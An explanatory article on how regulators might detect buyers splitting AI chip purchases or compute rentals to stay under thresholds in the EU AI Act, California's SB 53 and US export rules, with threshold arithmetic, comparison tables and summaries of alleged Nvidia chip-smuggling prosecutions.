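# Detecting Split Purchases of AI Computing Power

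## What structuring is and how computing power is counted

Structuring means dividing one large transaction into smaller ones to avoid a reporting or licensing rule. The term comes from American banking. A US bank must file a Currency Transaction Report when a customer deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash in a day, and some customers break a large sum into smaller deposits to avoid the report, which is itself a crime. Some rules on artificial intelligence (AI) likewise apply only above a set amount of computing power, and a buyer can try to stay under that threshold by spreading an acquisition of chips or rented machine time over several companies, sites, accounts or suppliers.

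### The bank offence

The $10,000 threshold is old and may be raised. The House Financial Services Committee (2026) called the filing thresholds outdated in a letter to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that runs the system. PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026) reported in September that the Treasury may raise the thresholds.

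Two provisions work together but bind different people. The one that binds banks is an aggregation rule, which determines which separate transactions are added together before anyone compares the total with the threshold. Under *Aggregation* in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, a bank counts all its domestic branches as one institution. It must treat several cash transactions as one only if it knows that they are by or for the same person and they total more than $10,000 paid in or paid out in one business day.

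The offence applies to the customer and is much broader than the bank's duty to report. *Appendix G* of the manual for bank examiners from the FFIEC, a council of US bank regulators, quotes the definition. A person structures by conducting or attempting cash transactions, alone or with or for others, in any amount, at one or more institutions, on one or more days, "for the purpose of evading" the report. Someone who takes $6,000 to each of two unrelated banks on one afternoon triggers no report at either, but still commits the offence if they did it to avoid the report. The IRS's *Structuring* (2025), a manual for the tax agency's examiners, adds that the broad definition does not expand a bank's duty to file currency reports. A bank that notices the pattern may instead have to file a suspicious activity report.

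The U.S. Code section *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* also covers people who assist in structuring or who cause a bank to file a report with a material omission or misstatement. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or ten if the offender is also breaking another federal law or if the structuring is part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in twelve months.

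Intent separates structuring from ordinary small transactions, and the amounts alone rarely prove it. The FFIEC manual gives the example of a customer who deposits $9,900 in cash on Monday and another $9,900 on Wednesday. Examiners should not assume this is structuring, and the bank should first look at the account's history and the nature of the business. According to the IRS manual, a shop may deposit its takings several times a day because its insurance policy limits the cash it can keep on the premises. Structuring is illegal even when the money comes from an honest source.

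The intent that prosecutors must prove has changed. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Structuring*, an archived page from its manual for prosecutors, Congress created the offence in October 1986 in response to drug money, after several appeals courts had held that splitting deposits was not a crime. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the U.S. Supreme Court held that prosecutors had to show the defendant knew that structuring was unlawful, and many pending cases collapsed because investigators had not gathered that evidence. Congress removed the requirement the same year, and prosecutors now need to show only that the defendant acted to evade the report.

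### From cash to computing power

The idea crossed into AI policy with Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. They proposed that companies renting out large amounts of computing power ("compute", in the field's jargon) should verify their biggest customers much as banks do, and they looked at what had gone wrong in banking. Structuring was one of the problems. In AI, they wrote, it could mean breaking a compute-intensive project into sub-projects that each fall below the reporting threshold. (They credit the 2001 Patriot Act with making structuring a crime; that act only extended the 1986 law.)

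*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) uses the term "compute structuring" and extends the idea to developers who modify a computing job to avoid regulation, as well as those who split it. Here, compute structuring means dividing or altering the acquisition or use of computing power to avoid a reporting or licensing rule.

Regulators care about computing power because it is easier to observe than the other ingredients of AI. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes computing power as a stand-in for an AI system's capability and calls it "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable", unlike training data or the capabilities themselves. Excludable means a seller can refuse to supply it.

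The comparison with banking has limits. The US structuring statute concerns cash and monetary instruments, so it does not cover a company that splits an order for chips. Whether that is unlawful depends on the AI or export rule in question, and a rule can have an aggregation clause without making evasion a separate offence. Legitimate activity may also differ. Cash deposits of a few thousand dollars are common, but Egan and Heim predicted in 2023 that most AI customers would use far less computing power than a well-chosen threshold and a few would use far more. If so, a customer just under the threshold would stand out, but this would be little help in detecting a buyer who splits an order into much smaller pieces.

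### What a buyer can divide

Suppose a rule applies from 2,000 chips upwards and a developer wants the use of 4,000. The developer could divide ownership, location or work.

Dividing ownership means using several buyers. For example, four companies might each order 1,000 chips without naming the person behind them. All 4,000 chips may end up in the same building. Counting chips per buyer misses the total unless someone traces the companies to their beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls them. Egan and Heim list shell companies among the main risks to their own scheme for this reason.

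A buyer that splits a purchase by location may be a single company that doesn't hide its identity. If it installs 1,000 chips at each of four sites, counting by owner would reveal all 4,000 chips, even though no single site exceeds the threshold.

A customer can divide the work without buying hardware, by renting chips from cloud companies and spreading one project over several accounts, providers or jobs. The pieces can run one after another, each continuing from the partly finished model the last one produced, or side by side, exchanging results periodically. Seferis and Fist discuss both methods, along with a related tactic they call masking, in which the developer disguises a job as something else. Masking doesn't divide the work, but it has the same purpose and falls under the wider definition.

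A determined buyer can combine these methods, but each also occurs for innocent reasons. Subsidiaries of one group often buy separately, and companies build where they can get electricity. AI developers normally run many jobs while developing one model. Egan and Heim estimate that total computing use during development is two to four times that of the training itself. As with the bank examiner's two $9,900 deposits, a detection method has to find the connection between the pieces and then some evidence of why they are separate.

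### Why training has usually needed chips in one place

$12,000 split between two banks buys as much as $12,000 in one, but chips split between several places can be less useful for training an AI model. A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters. In training, the chips run a batch of examples through the model, measure the error, adjust the parameters slightly to reduce it, and repeat this many times. A single chip would take too long to train a leading model, so developers spread the work over thousands. In the simplest arrangement, as Seferis and Fist explain, every chip holds a copy of the model and works on its own batch, and all the chips combine their adjustments after each step before continuing. When the model is too big for one chip's memory, developers also split the model across chips, which must then pass intermediate results to one another within every step. Slow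 links leave expensive hardware idle, so data centres join AI chips with special high-speed connections. According to Egan and Heim, this is also why developers prefer one large linked cluster to the same number of chips scattered over several places.

This matters for detection because chips bought through four companies would usually have to be brought back together in one building, which would use a conspicuous amount of power. That assumption has become less safe. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) points out that many proposals for regulating computing power rely on it, but newer training algorithms could let developers train models without a single large facility.

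### Who sees what along the supply chain

Several companies usually handle a chip before anyone trains a model on it. A company such as Nvidia designs the chip and pays a contract manufacturer to produce it. Server makers mount the chips in machines, often eight to a machine, and sell these directly or through distributors. The machines go into a data centre, whose operator may own them or only rent space and power to their owner. Many AI developers own no chips and rent time from a cloud provider. Some large buyers skip some of these steps, but a typical sale leaves traces at each one.

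| Link | What it ordinarily sees | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chip designer | Models and quantities shipped, and its direct customers | Where the chips go after a resale |
| Server maker | Serial numbers, the ordering company, the delivery address | Orders the same buyer places with rival makers |
| Distributor | Its own buyers, their payments, the end user they declare | Whether the declared end user is the real one |
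| Data-centre operator | Tenants, floor space, power use | What a tenant's machines compute, and the tenant's other sites |
| Cloud provider | Chip type and number, hours used, network traffic, billing identity | The customer's code and data, and its accounts at rival providers |
| Cloud customer | The purpose of the work | Who stands behind its own clients, if it resells the time |

The cloud provider has the most information about a customer's use of computing power. Customers must specify in advance the number and type of machines they want and for how long, and Seferis and Fist note that providers already log network bandwidth and energy use to maintain their equipment. Egan and Heim add that orders on this scale, worth tens of millions of dollars, usually go through a sales team, so a provider tends to know about a large customer before the work starts. However, privacy terms prevent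 the provider from looking at the customer's code or data.

No company in the chip supply chain has complete information about sales, and a similar problem arises in banking. FinCEN once considered a customer who gave cash to one agent of a money-transfer firm and, on the same day, gave $7,000 to a second agent to wire to the same recipient. Neither agent knew of the other payment, but the firm could see both. For chips, the natural place to look is also further up the chain, since one designer may supply several server makers and dozens of resellers. But the designer knows less about individual buyers with every resale. It could add up the quantities but often lacks the buyers' names, which are held by distributors who each handle only part of the total.

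### Units and their arithmetic

Rules count computing power in two ways, as a total of work done or as the speed of the hardware.

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. A model's training compute is the number of FLOP used to train it. Computing speed is measured in FLOP per second, written FLOP/s, which is easy to confuse with FLOP, a count of operations.

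US export controls score the speed of a chip as its total processing performance (TPP). The score is the chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip introduced in 2022, performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers:

989 × 16 = 15,824 TPP

On 8-bit numbers the chip is about twice as fast, but the length halves, so the score hardly moves. Scores add up across chips, and 1,700 H100s come to

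1,700 × 15,824 = 26,900,800, or about 26.9 million TPP.

If four companies buy 425 chips each, each company's total is about 6.7 million, and the combined total of 26.9 million is visible only when someone adds the four together.

Analysts often convert mixed hardware into H100-equivalents, where one unit is hardware as fast as one H100. The older Nvidia A100 has a TPP of 4,992, a little under a third of an H100's, so it takes about 5,400 A100s to match the 1,700 H100s above. The conversion makes it harder to hide a large acquisition by buying a larger number of weaker chips. It is rough, though, because it counts only peak arithmetic speed and leaves out memory and the speed of the links between chips, which also affect how well the hardware trains a model.

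Training compute depends not only on the hardware but also on how long the chips run and what share of their peak speed they achieve. Cloud companies bill by the chip-hour, so a provider can estimate the total from its invoices without opening a customer's files. Egan and Heim thought a FLOP threshold workable for this reason. Seferis and Fist give 100 days as the typical length of a large training run. Over that time, the 1,700 H100s would perform about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP at full speed. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another, and if they average 40 percent of peak, the total is about 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

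The same quantity can be estimated from the model. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, a token being a word or piece of a word in the training text. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of text therefore needs about

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

or some 108 days on the cluster just described.

Half as many chips would do the same job in about 216 days, if they ran equally efficiently. A developer can't extend training indefinitely, because a model that arrives late is out of date, and Seferis and Fist assume that nobody will wait longer than about 18 months. Within that limit, the choice of unit affects what a threshold catches, because halving the cluster halves its TPP but leaves the total FLOP of the run unchanged.

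## Current thresholds and how they add up separate purchases

The European Union and California set their thresholds in FLOP, counted over the training of one model, regardless of who owned the chips or where they were. US export officials set theirs in TPP, counted over hardware. A TPP threshold therefore also needs a rule for whether to add up the chips of one buyer, one building or several linked buildings, and most of the scope for splitting purchases comes from that choice.

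Three of the thresholds discussed here are in force in December 2026: the EU's, California's and one in a US export rule published on 19 November. Two older US hardware thresholds have lapsed, and a much lower one exists only in a draft treaty.

### Thresholds on training

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider is the company that develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market. It must notify the European Commission within two weeks after the model reaches the threshold or the provider learns that it will. The provider must then assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine providers a year later.

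The total is cumulative and has no time limit. In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the Commission counts all computing that contributes to a model's capabilities, including the main training run, later fine-tuning and the generation of private training data. It leaves out purely diagnostic work such as evaluations. A developer therefore can't lower the total by pausing a run and continuing it at another site or with another cloud provider.

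A model handed from one company to another is harder to classify. Under the guidelines, anything a provider does to a model after the main training run, or has someone else do on its behalf, counts as work on the same model. An independent company that modifies the model normally becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third as much computing power as the original training. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and a sister company adds 2 × 10²⁴. The total of 1.1 × 10²⁵ is over the 10²⁵ threshold, but the duty to notify may depend on whether the sister company was working on the first company's behalf. Even below 10²⁵ FLOP, the Act lets the Commission designate a model as posing systemic risk on grounds such as its capabilities and number of users.

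California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its threshold is 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's, and the count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or other material changes. Developers of models above the threshold must publish information about their models and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

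For its $500 million revenue test, SB 53 adds the revenue of affiliates, meaning companies under common control, but it has no similar provision for computing power. It defines a "frontier developer" as a person who has used, or intends to use, more than the threshold amount of computing power to train a model. Under a literal reading, three sister companies that each contributed a third of the computing power for one training run might all fall below the threshold. A court could well reject that reading, since the three would have produced one model above the threshold.

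Neither law requires anyone to report chip purchases or gives cloud providers a role in counting computing power. Regulators depend mostly on the developer's own estimate. The definitions cover most kinds of splitting, but they do little to help regulators find a developer that doesn't report itself.

### Two lapsed US hardware thresholds

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies to report large computing clusters, as well as training runs above 10²⁶ operations, to the US Commerce Department. A cluster counted if its machines stood in a single data centre, had network links faster than 100 gigabits per second, and had a combined peak speed of at least 10²⁰ operations per second. At the H100's 16-bit speed, that is

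10²⁰ ÷ (989 × 10¹²) ≈ 101,000 chips,

or about half as many at its 8-bit speed. The order did not specify which to use.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, proposed a permanent version in September 2024, with quarterly reports. It kept the 10²⁰ figure but raised the network speed threshold to 300 gigabits per second. It also dropped the requirement that the machines be in one data centre, so several sites with fast enough links could have counted as one cluster. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and BIS never finalised the proposal.

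Both the order and the proposed rule measured a cluster's current size, so a company that built one up over several years had to report it once it was large enough. They differed on clusters split between sites. Under the order, a company with 60,000 H100s at each of two sites had nothing to report (on the 16-bit count), however fast the link between them, whereas under the proposed rule the need to report would have depended on the link's speed.

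The second threshold came in the last week of the Biden administration, with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule extended licence requirements for advanced chips to the whole world, set quotas for many countries, and placed a control on the unpublished weights (trained parameters) of certain advanced models.

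The rule had an exception for small orders. According to the law firm Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking*, exporters could send any one ultimate consignee up to 26.9 million TPP of chips, or 1,700 H100s, per calendar year without a licence. The limit applied to the year's total and not to the number of shipments, so a buyer gained nothing by splitting an order. But the count restarted each January, so a consignee could have received 1,700 H100s in December and another 1,700 a few weeks later.

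The exception had two safeguards. Exporters had to notify BIS of sales above a lower threshold, and they could not use the exception for sales through distributors. The second safeguard addressed resale, in which the seller no longer knows who the final buyer is.

Counting per ultimate consignee lets a corporate group split purchases among its subsidiaries, since the ultimate consignee is the party named in the export papers and each subsidiary can be named separately. Another part of the same rule was stricter and counted the whole group together. According to CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces US trade regulations, one class of approved data-centre operators could not place more than 25 percent of their total computing power outside a list of favoured countries. That total included chips owned by the operator "and all its subsidiary and parent entities". Officials could ask for this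 accounting from a few large companies that had applied for approval, but an exporter filling a small order would have found it much harder to establish what every company in the customer's group had bought that year.

The rule never took practical effect. After protests from industry and allied governments, BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that companies were then unsure whether the parts of the rule that restated earlier guidance still applied. BIS formally rescinded most of the rule on 19 November 2026, in the same document that introduced the current threshold.

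### The US rule of November 2026

Until that month, US export law largely did not restrict renting computing power. BIS concluded in January 2009 that its regulations did not cover supplying computing capacity through a cloud, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). So a Chinese company that could not import H100s could still rent them in another country.

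The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricts such rentals. It is an interim final rule, so it took effect on publication, while BIS accepts comments until 19 January 2027. Its authorship is unusual. In its press release, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the agency attributes the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council. ("Super intelligence" is simply this administration's official term for AI.)

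The main licence requirement is in section 744.24 of the export regulations. It covers exporting advanced chips or servers, re-exporting them from one foreign country to another, and transferring them within a country. Anyone doing so needs a licence if they have "knowledge" that the hardware will go to a data centre that supplies a significant volume of computing power to certain foreign companies. These are companies that have their headquarters in Macau or in a Country Group D:5 country, or whose ultimate parent does. Country Group D:5 consists of countries under a US arms embargo, including China.

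A volume is significant above 12 million TPP. In H100s, this is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758 chips.

It takes far fewer of the newer models. Nvidia's B200 scores about 36,000 TPP, so some 330 of them reach the threshold.

The rule requires a licence to move the hardware, depending on what the hardware will be used for. The news site AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) loosely describes this as treating remote access as an export. Wiley Rein finds that the rule narrows the old position on cloud services without entirely overturning it. BIS will decide licence applications case by case, and it exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops.

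Morrison Foerster explains that under section 744.24, a covered American chip remains subject to US controls even inside a foreign-made server. Foreign-made products are normally exempt if American parts make up a small enough share of their value, but that exemption does not apply here.

**Linked data centres.** The 12 million TPP can be at a single data centre or spread over "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster describes these as sites whose networks let them pool resources, share work and copy data, so that they operate "as a unified whole". The 2023 order and the 2024 proposal set a minimum network speed. This test instead depends on what the network is for, so a company cannot avoid it just by choosing a slightly slower connection.

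In October 2026, WhiteFibre began selling access to two data centres 83 kilometres apart that appear to customers as one cluster (Lagonsin, 2026, *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster*). Facilities joined like this seem to fit the definition well. The definition is harder to apply when a customer rents 500 H100s from each of two unrelated operators and uses its own software to exchange results between them over the internet. The customer runs the two groups of chips as one system, but the operators have not linked their facilities and may not know about each other. Even if the definition covers this arrangement, neither operator could easily tell that it applied.

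**Which customers to combine.** It is less clear whether BIS adds together the chips of separate customers at one site. The rule's summary refers to data centres that supply "companies" from the listed places, while its background section refers to access for "an entity". Three unrelated Chinese customers with 300 H100s each would exceed the threshold if BIS counts per data centre, with a total of 900, but not if it counts per customer. Under a per-customer count, three sister companies might also stay below the threshold unless BIS treats them as one customer. The test of where the ultimate parent is headquartered determines which customers the rule covers, not whose chips to combine. Morrison Foerster call the threshold and how aggregation works key issues for companies to raise in their comments. The firm also suggests that operators with several sites consider keeping the computing power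 that serves customers from the listed places separate from the rest.

An exporter needs a licence under this section only if it knows of the intended use at the time of the transaction. A bank's duty to add up cash deposits also depends on knowledge, but export law defines the word broadly. It includes awareness that something is highly probable, which officials can infer from a person's conscious disregard or wilful avoidance of the facts. *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026), from the law firm Morgan Lewis, described BIS's growing emphasis on this full definition as the most important trend in enforcement.

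The new rule adds a duty for data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories to carry out "robust due diligence" and find out whether anyone in the listed countries owns or controls a customer, even through intermediaries. A seller that asks no questions is therefore in a poor position if its customer turns out to have a Chinese parent. It is in a better position if it asked and the customer gave a convincing false answer, which is what a careful front company tries to do.

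Chips can reach a data centre lawfully and later be used to serve a restricted customer. The data centre's owner or operator, or whoever else makes that transfer, must obtain a licence, even if it took no part in the original export. This affects purchases spread over time. An operator that assigns 700 H100s to a Chinese customer in its first year is below the threshold, but it needs a licence before it adds another 100.

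Data centres that were already serving such customers above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". This wording suggests that BIS expects to enforce the rule abroad by cutting off operators' supply of new chips, since fining a foreign operator may be difficult. The agency also threatens consequences for countries that tolerate evasion, including import restrictions and new licence requirements.

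Deliberate splitting can break the law even if every piece is below the threshold. The export regulations have long had a general ban on transactions intended to evade them, much like the intent clause in the offence of structuring cash. An operator may keep a customer's purchases below the threshold to avoid applying for a licence. But if it secretly supplies the same customer through a second company to hide the total, a prosecutor with proof of that purpose would have a case for evasion.

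A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS considers to have an unusually high risk of diversion. This requirement depends on the destination and has no 12 million TPP allowance, so splitting an order does not avoid it.

Companies headquartered in the United States, or whose ultimate parent is, are exempt if someone files reports on the shipments. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes these as monthly reports by the exempt companies, whereas Morrison Foerster wrote that the exporter, re-exporter or transferor must file them. The difference affects who holds the records. An exporter can list its own shipments to a customer, but it may not know what the customer bought from other exporters.

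### A draft treaty with a threshold of 16 chips

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) proposes the lowest threshold. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt to developing AI smarter than humans. Its draft treaty would require governments to find and register every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents and keep it in a facility open to monitoring. Chips would count as one cluster if they were in the same place, were connected by fast enough links or worked on jobs together. No government has adopted the draft.

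Sixteen H100s fit in two ordinary servers. The number looks less strange beside the treaty's limit on training, which is 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the EU threshold. At 40 percent of peak speed, 16 H100s perform

16 × (989 × 10¹²) × 0.4 × (3.15 × 10⁷ seconds) ≈ 2 × 10²³ FLOP

in a year, so they would need about five years to reach the limit. A developer with one unregistered cluster could not do much. It would have to link many of them, and the treaty would then count them as one.

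Under the November 2026 rule, a customer could have 758 H100s without exceeding 12 million TPP. Those chips could perform about 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a year and 1.4 × 10²⁵ in 18 months, the longest run that Seferis and Fist consider realistic. The customer could therefore train a model above the EU threshold, but would need more than ten years to reach California's 10²⁶.

### One acquisition divided three ways

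A developer that wants 2,100 H100s, or 33.2 million TPP, could divide them into three lots of 700. Each lot comes to 11.1 million TPP, below both the 12 million of the November rule and the 26.9 million of the Diffusion Rule's exception. At 40 percent of peak speed, all 2,100 chips together would pass 10²⁵ FLOP in about 140 days, while a single lot would take about 14 months.

The table compares three ways to split a purchase: among companies with the same parent, among one company's sites, or over three years. It assumes the developer is the kind each rule covers. The thresholds for California's rule and the cluster report are too high for 2,100 chips to reach in a realistic time, so those rows use a larger acquisition.

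| Rule and status | Three sister companies | Three sites | Three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, in force | Together if they train one model for the same provider | Together for one model | Together for one model |
| California SB 53, in force | Probably together for one model, though the wording leaves room for dispute | Together for one model | Together for one model |
| US cluster report, revoked in 2025 | Unclear if they own parts of one cluster | Separate under the order; together under the proposed rule if the links were fast enough | Together once the cluster is large enough |
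| AI Diffusion Rule exception, rescinded | Separate if each is an ultimate consignee | Together if one consignee receives them all | Separate, because the count restarts each January |
| Section 744.24, in force | Depends on whether BIS counts per customer or per data centre | Together only if the data centres are linked | Together while the customer has access to all the chips |
| Draft treaty, not adopted | Together if they share a site or network | Each site needs registering anyway | Together, and the first lot already needs registering |

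The two rules that count FLOP best handle computing split across sites and years, because they add all the computation for a model into one total. They would miss a developer that used the three lots for three separate models, though that developer would not have one large model.

Section 744.24 handles gradual buying well, which was the main weakness of the Diffusion Rule's annual count. But it measures how much hardware a customer can use at once. Someone who rents 700 H100s for three years gets as much computation as someone who rents 2,100 for one year, but only the second customer exceeds the threshold. A customer that switches providers each year would also stay below the threshold, however much computation it accumulated.

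Buyers can still get around the hardware rules by splitting purchases between sites or between companies with the same owner. An investigator needs network records or the operators' contracts to show that two data centres are linked. Proving that two buyers have the same owner requires company registers and payment records, which may lead to a nominee who holds the shares for somebody else.

### How low to set the threshold

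A lower threshold forces a buyer to divide a large acquisition into more pieces. A buyer who wanted 100,000 H100s in a single year would have needed 59 consignees under the Diffusion Rule's exception. Buying in lots of 758 chips would take 132 consignees, and buying in lots of 16 would take 6,250. Each extra company needs a name, a bank account and a plausible reason for buying chips, and each gives a seller or an official another chance to notice something suspicious.

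A simple model gives an idea of the effect. If each piece has an independent 2 percent chance of exposure, the chance that at least one of *n* pieces comes to light is

1 − 0.98ⁿ.

If each piece has an independent 2 percent chance of being detected, the chance of detecting at least one is about 70 percent for 59 pieces and 93 percent for 132. This model overstates the benefit of low thresholds. Front companies set up by the same people tend to share the same weaknesses, so the chances are not independent. A lower threshold also brings in more innocent buyers, so if the number of officials stays the same, each filing gets less attention and the 2 percent chance falls.

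Newer training methods strengthen the case for a low threshold. If developers can train models without one large facility, as Rahman suggests, a threshold designed for such facilities would miss a network of smaller ones. Some researchers have proposed a threshold on chip memory for the same reason. Faster chips weaken that case, because they make a fixed TPP threshold stricter over time. The limit that allows 758 H100s allows fewer than half as many B200s, and a later generation may reach it with a few dozen chips. Inflation has tightened the $10,000 cash threshold in a similar way.

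SIA (2025), the trade association of US chipmakers, argued against the Diffusion Rule's broad controls. It said the rule imposed licences and quotas on mainstream products "regardless of use case or cluster size", including consumer products and older chips already in use. BIS had written that the rule would address only the starkest risks and leave most AI technology alone, a claim SIA called "simply incorrect".

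The low-volume exception partly addresses this complaint, since few ordinary buyers want 1,700 H100s in a year. But buyers still had to qualify for it, and the ban on distributors, intended to prevent hidden resale, would have affected small customers most because they often have no direct relationship with a manufacturer. The ban could have excluded some of the buyers that the exception was meant to spare.

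Evidence on the November 2026 rule is only a few weeks old. The research firm SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI. It also reports that Nvidia told partners to halt shipments of AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries and that banks put related loans on hold. These reports do not show how much of the burden fell on ordinary buyers. Some of that business presumably involved the Chinese customers that the rule targets, and some shipments may resume once companies have licences.

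The two parts of the rule probably differ a good deal in this respect. Under section 744.24, a data centre with no customers from the listed countries can grow to any size without a licence under that section, and its main burden is establishing who owns its customers. By contrast, a university in Malaysia or a start-up in Brazil now falls under the licence requirement for its country even if it wants only a single server of advanced chips.

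## How buyers hid large chip purchases in known cases

Between November 2025 and December 2026, US prosecutors announced at least five cases against people accused of sending, or trying to send, Nvidia's AI chips to China without a licence. The defendants allegedly lied about who was buying the chips, where they were going, or both. None of the five cases is known to involve splitting an order to stay under a numerical limit.

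Most of the details come from charging documents, so they are allegations rather than findings. Guilty pleas support parts of two cases, one in Houston and one in New York.

### False buyers

The Tampa case is the smallest of the five for which prosecutors gave figures. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens And Chinese Nationals Arrested For Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025), four people conspired from September 2023 to November 2025 to export Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand. They allegedly bought in the name of Janford Realtor, a Florida company owned by two of them, Hon Ning Ho and Cham Li. Despite its name, the company never took part in a property deal. A third defendant, Brian Raymond, allegedly supplied chips through his electronics company in Alabama.

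The group completed two exports, totalling 400 A100s, between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement stopped two more, one of ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers containing H100s and one of 50 H200s, a later Nvidia chip. The conspirators allegedly received more than $3.89 million from China. According to the indictment, they first found customers in China and then placed orders through Janford and a second US company (Fortune, 2025). Agents arrested all four in November 2025.

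In Houston, Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, using shipping papers that misdescribed the goods and the recipients. More than $50 million came from China to pay for them. Dennis (2026), in *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*, reports that Hsu bought the chips from a supplier in North Carolina and quotes the US attorney's description of Hao Global as a shell company with "virtually no assets or resources". The court set Hsu's sentencing for February 2026.

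The related charges are against Fanyue Gong, who owns a technology company in New York, and Benlin Yuan, who runs the Virginia subsidiary of a large Beijing IT company. According to the complaint against Gong, straw purchasers, who buy in their own name for somebody else, allegedly told sellers that the chips were for customers in the United States or in countries that needed no licence. Workers at several US warehouses then replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a nonexistent company, "SANDKYAN", and the export papers described the chips as generic computer parts. After federal authorities detained a shipment, Yuan allegedly discussed what story his company could tell to get it back.

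### False destinations

Earthmade Computer, near Los Angeles, looked like an ordinary business that sold servers and other computer equipment through its own website. Prosecutors allege that its owner, Greg Lui, bought more than $300 million worth of restricted servers in 2023 and 2024 and sent them to China through Malaysia and Singapore, using false documents that named permitted end users and destinations. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026), an FBI official alleged that Lui had sold the technology to the Chinese government. Agents arrested him on 1 October 2026.

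According to the charges reported in Kovar's *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (2026), Lui ordered 27 servers for about $7.6 million and had them sent to Kuala Lumpur. An alleged co-conspirator later admitted to an official in Malaysia that the servers had gone on to a buyer in China. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports that the papers for such shipments appeared valid when the goods left the United States because neither Malaysia nor Singapore required a licence at the time.

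An Atlanta case from March 2026 is broadly similar. Prosecutors accuse three men of conspiring from about May 2023 to obtain servers from a Californian company and ship them to Thailand for diversion to China, The Washington Times (2026) reported. The men may never have obtained the servers, as Nvidia said they did not pass its checks and received no chips from it, according to CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*.

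### Dummy servers in the New York case

The largest case concerns Super Micro Computer, a California server maker. Prosecutors call it only "the U.S. Manufacturer", but Fox News reported that the company had confirmed its links to the three men charged in March 2026. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw was a co-founder and board member, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a sales manager in Taiwan, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was a contractor. Super Micro, which is not a defendant, put Liaw and Chang on leave and ended its relationship with Sun.

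According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, Liaw and Chang directed executives of a Southeast Asian company, identified only as Company-1, to order servers as if for its own use. Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth between 2024 and 2025. Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States and shipped them to Company-1 through Taiwan. Company-1 then had a logistics firm repack them in unmarked boxes for shipment to China. At least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

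Super Micro's compliance staff were among those allegedly deceived. The defendants and Company-1's executives are said to have produced false records showing Company-1 as the end user, so that the manufacturer would approve the orders. When Super Micro audited the purchases in August 2025, the defendants allegedly filled the storage sites with thousands of dummy servers, which were non-working replicas of the real machines. The compliance team recorded 2,107 servers, according to EconoTimes. If each real server held eight H200s, which have the same TPP as H100s, their combined score would have been

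2,107 × 8 × 15,824 ≈ 267 million TPP,

or about 22 times the 12 million threshold that BIS set in November 2026.

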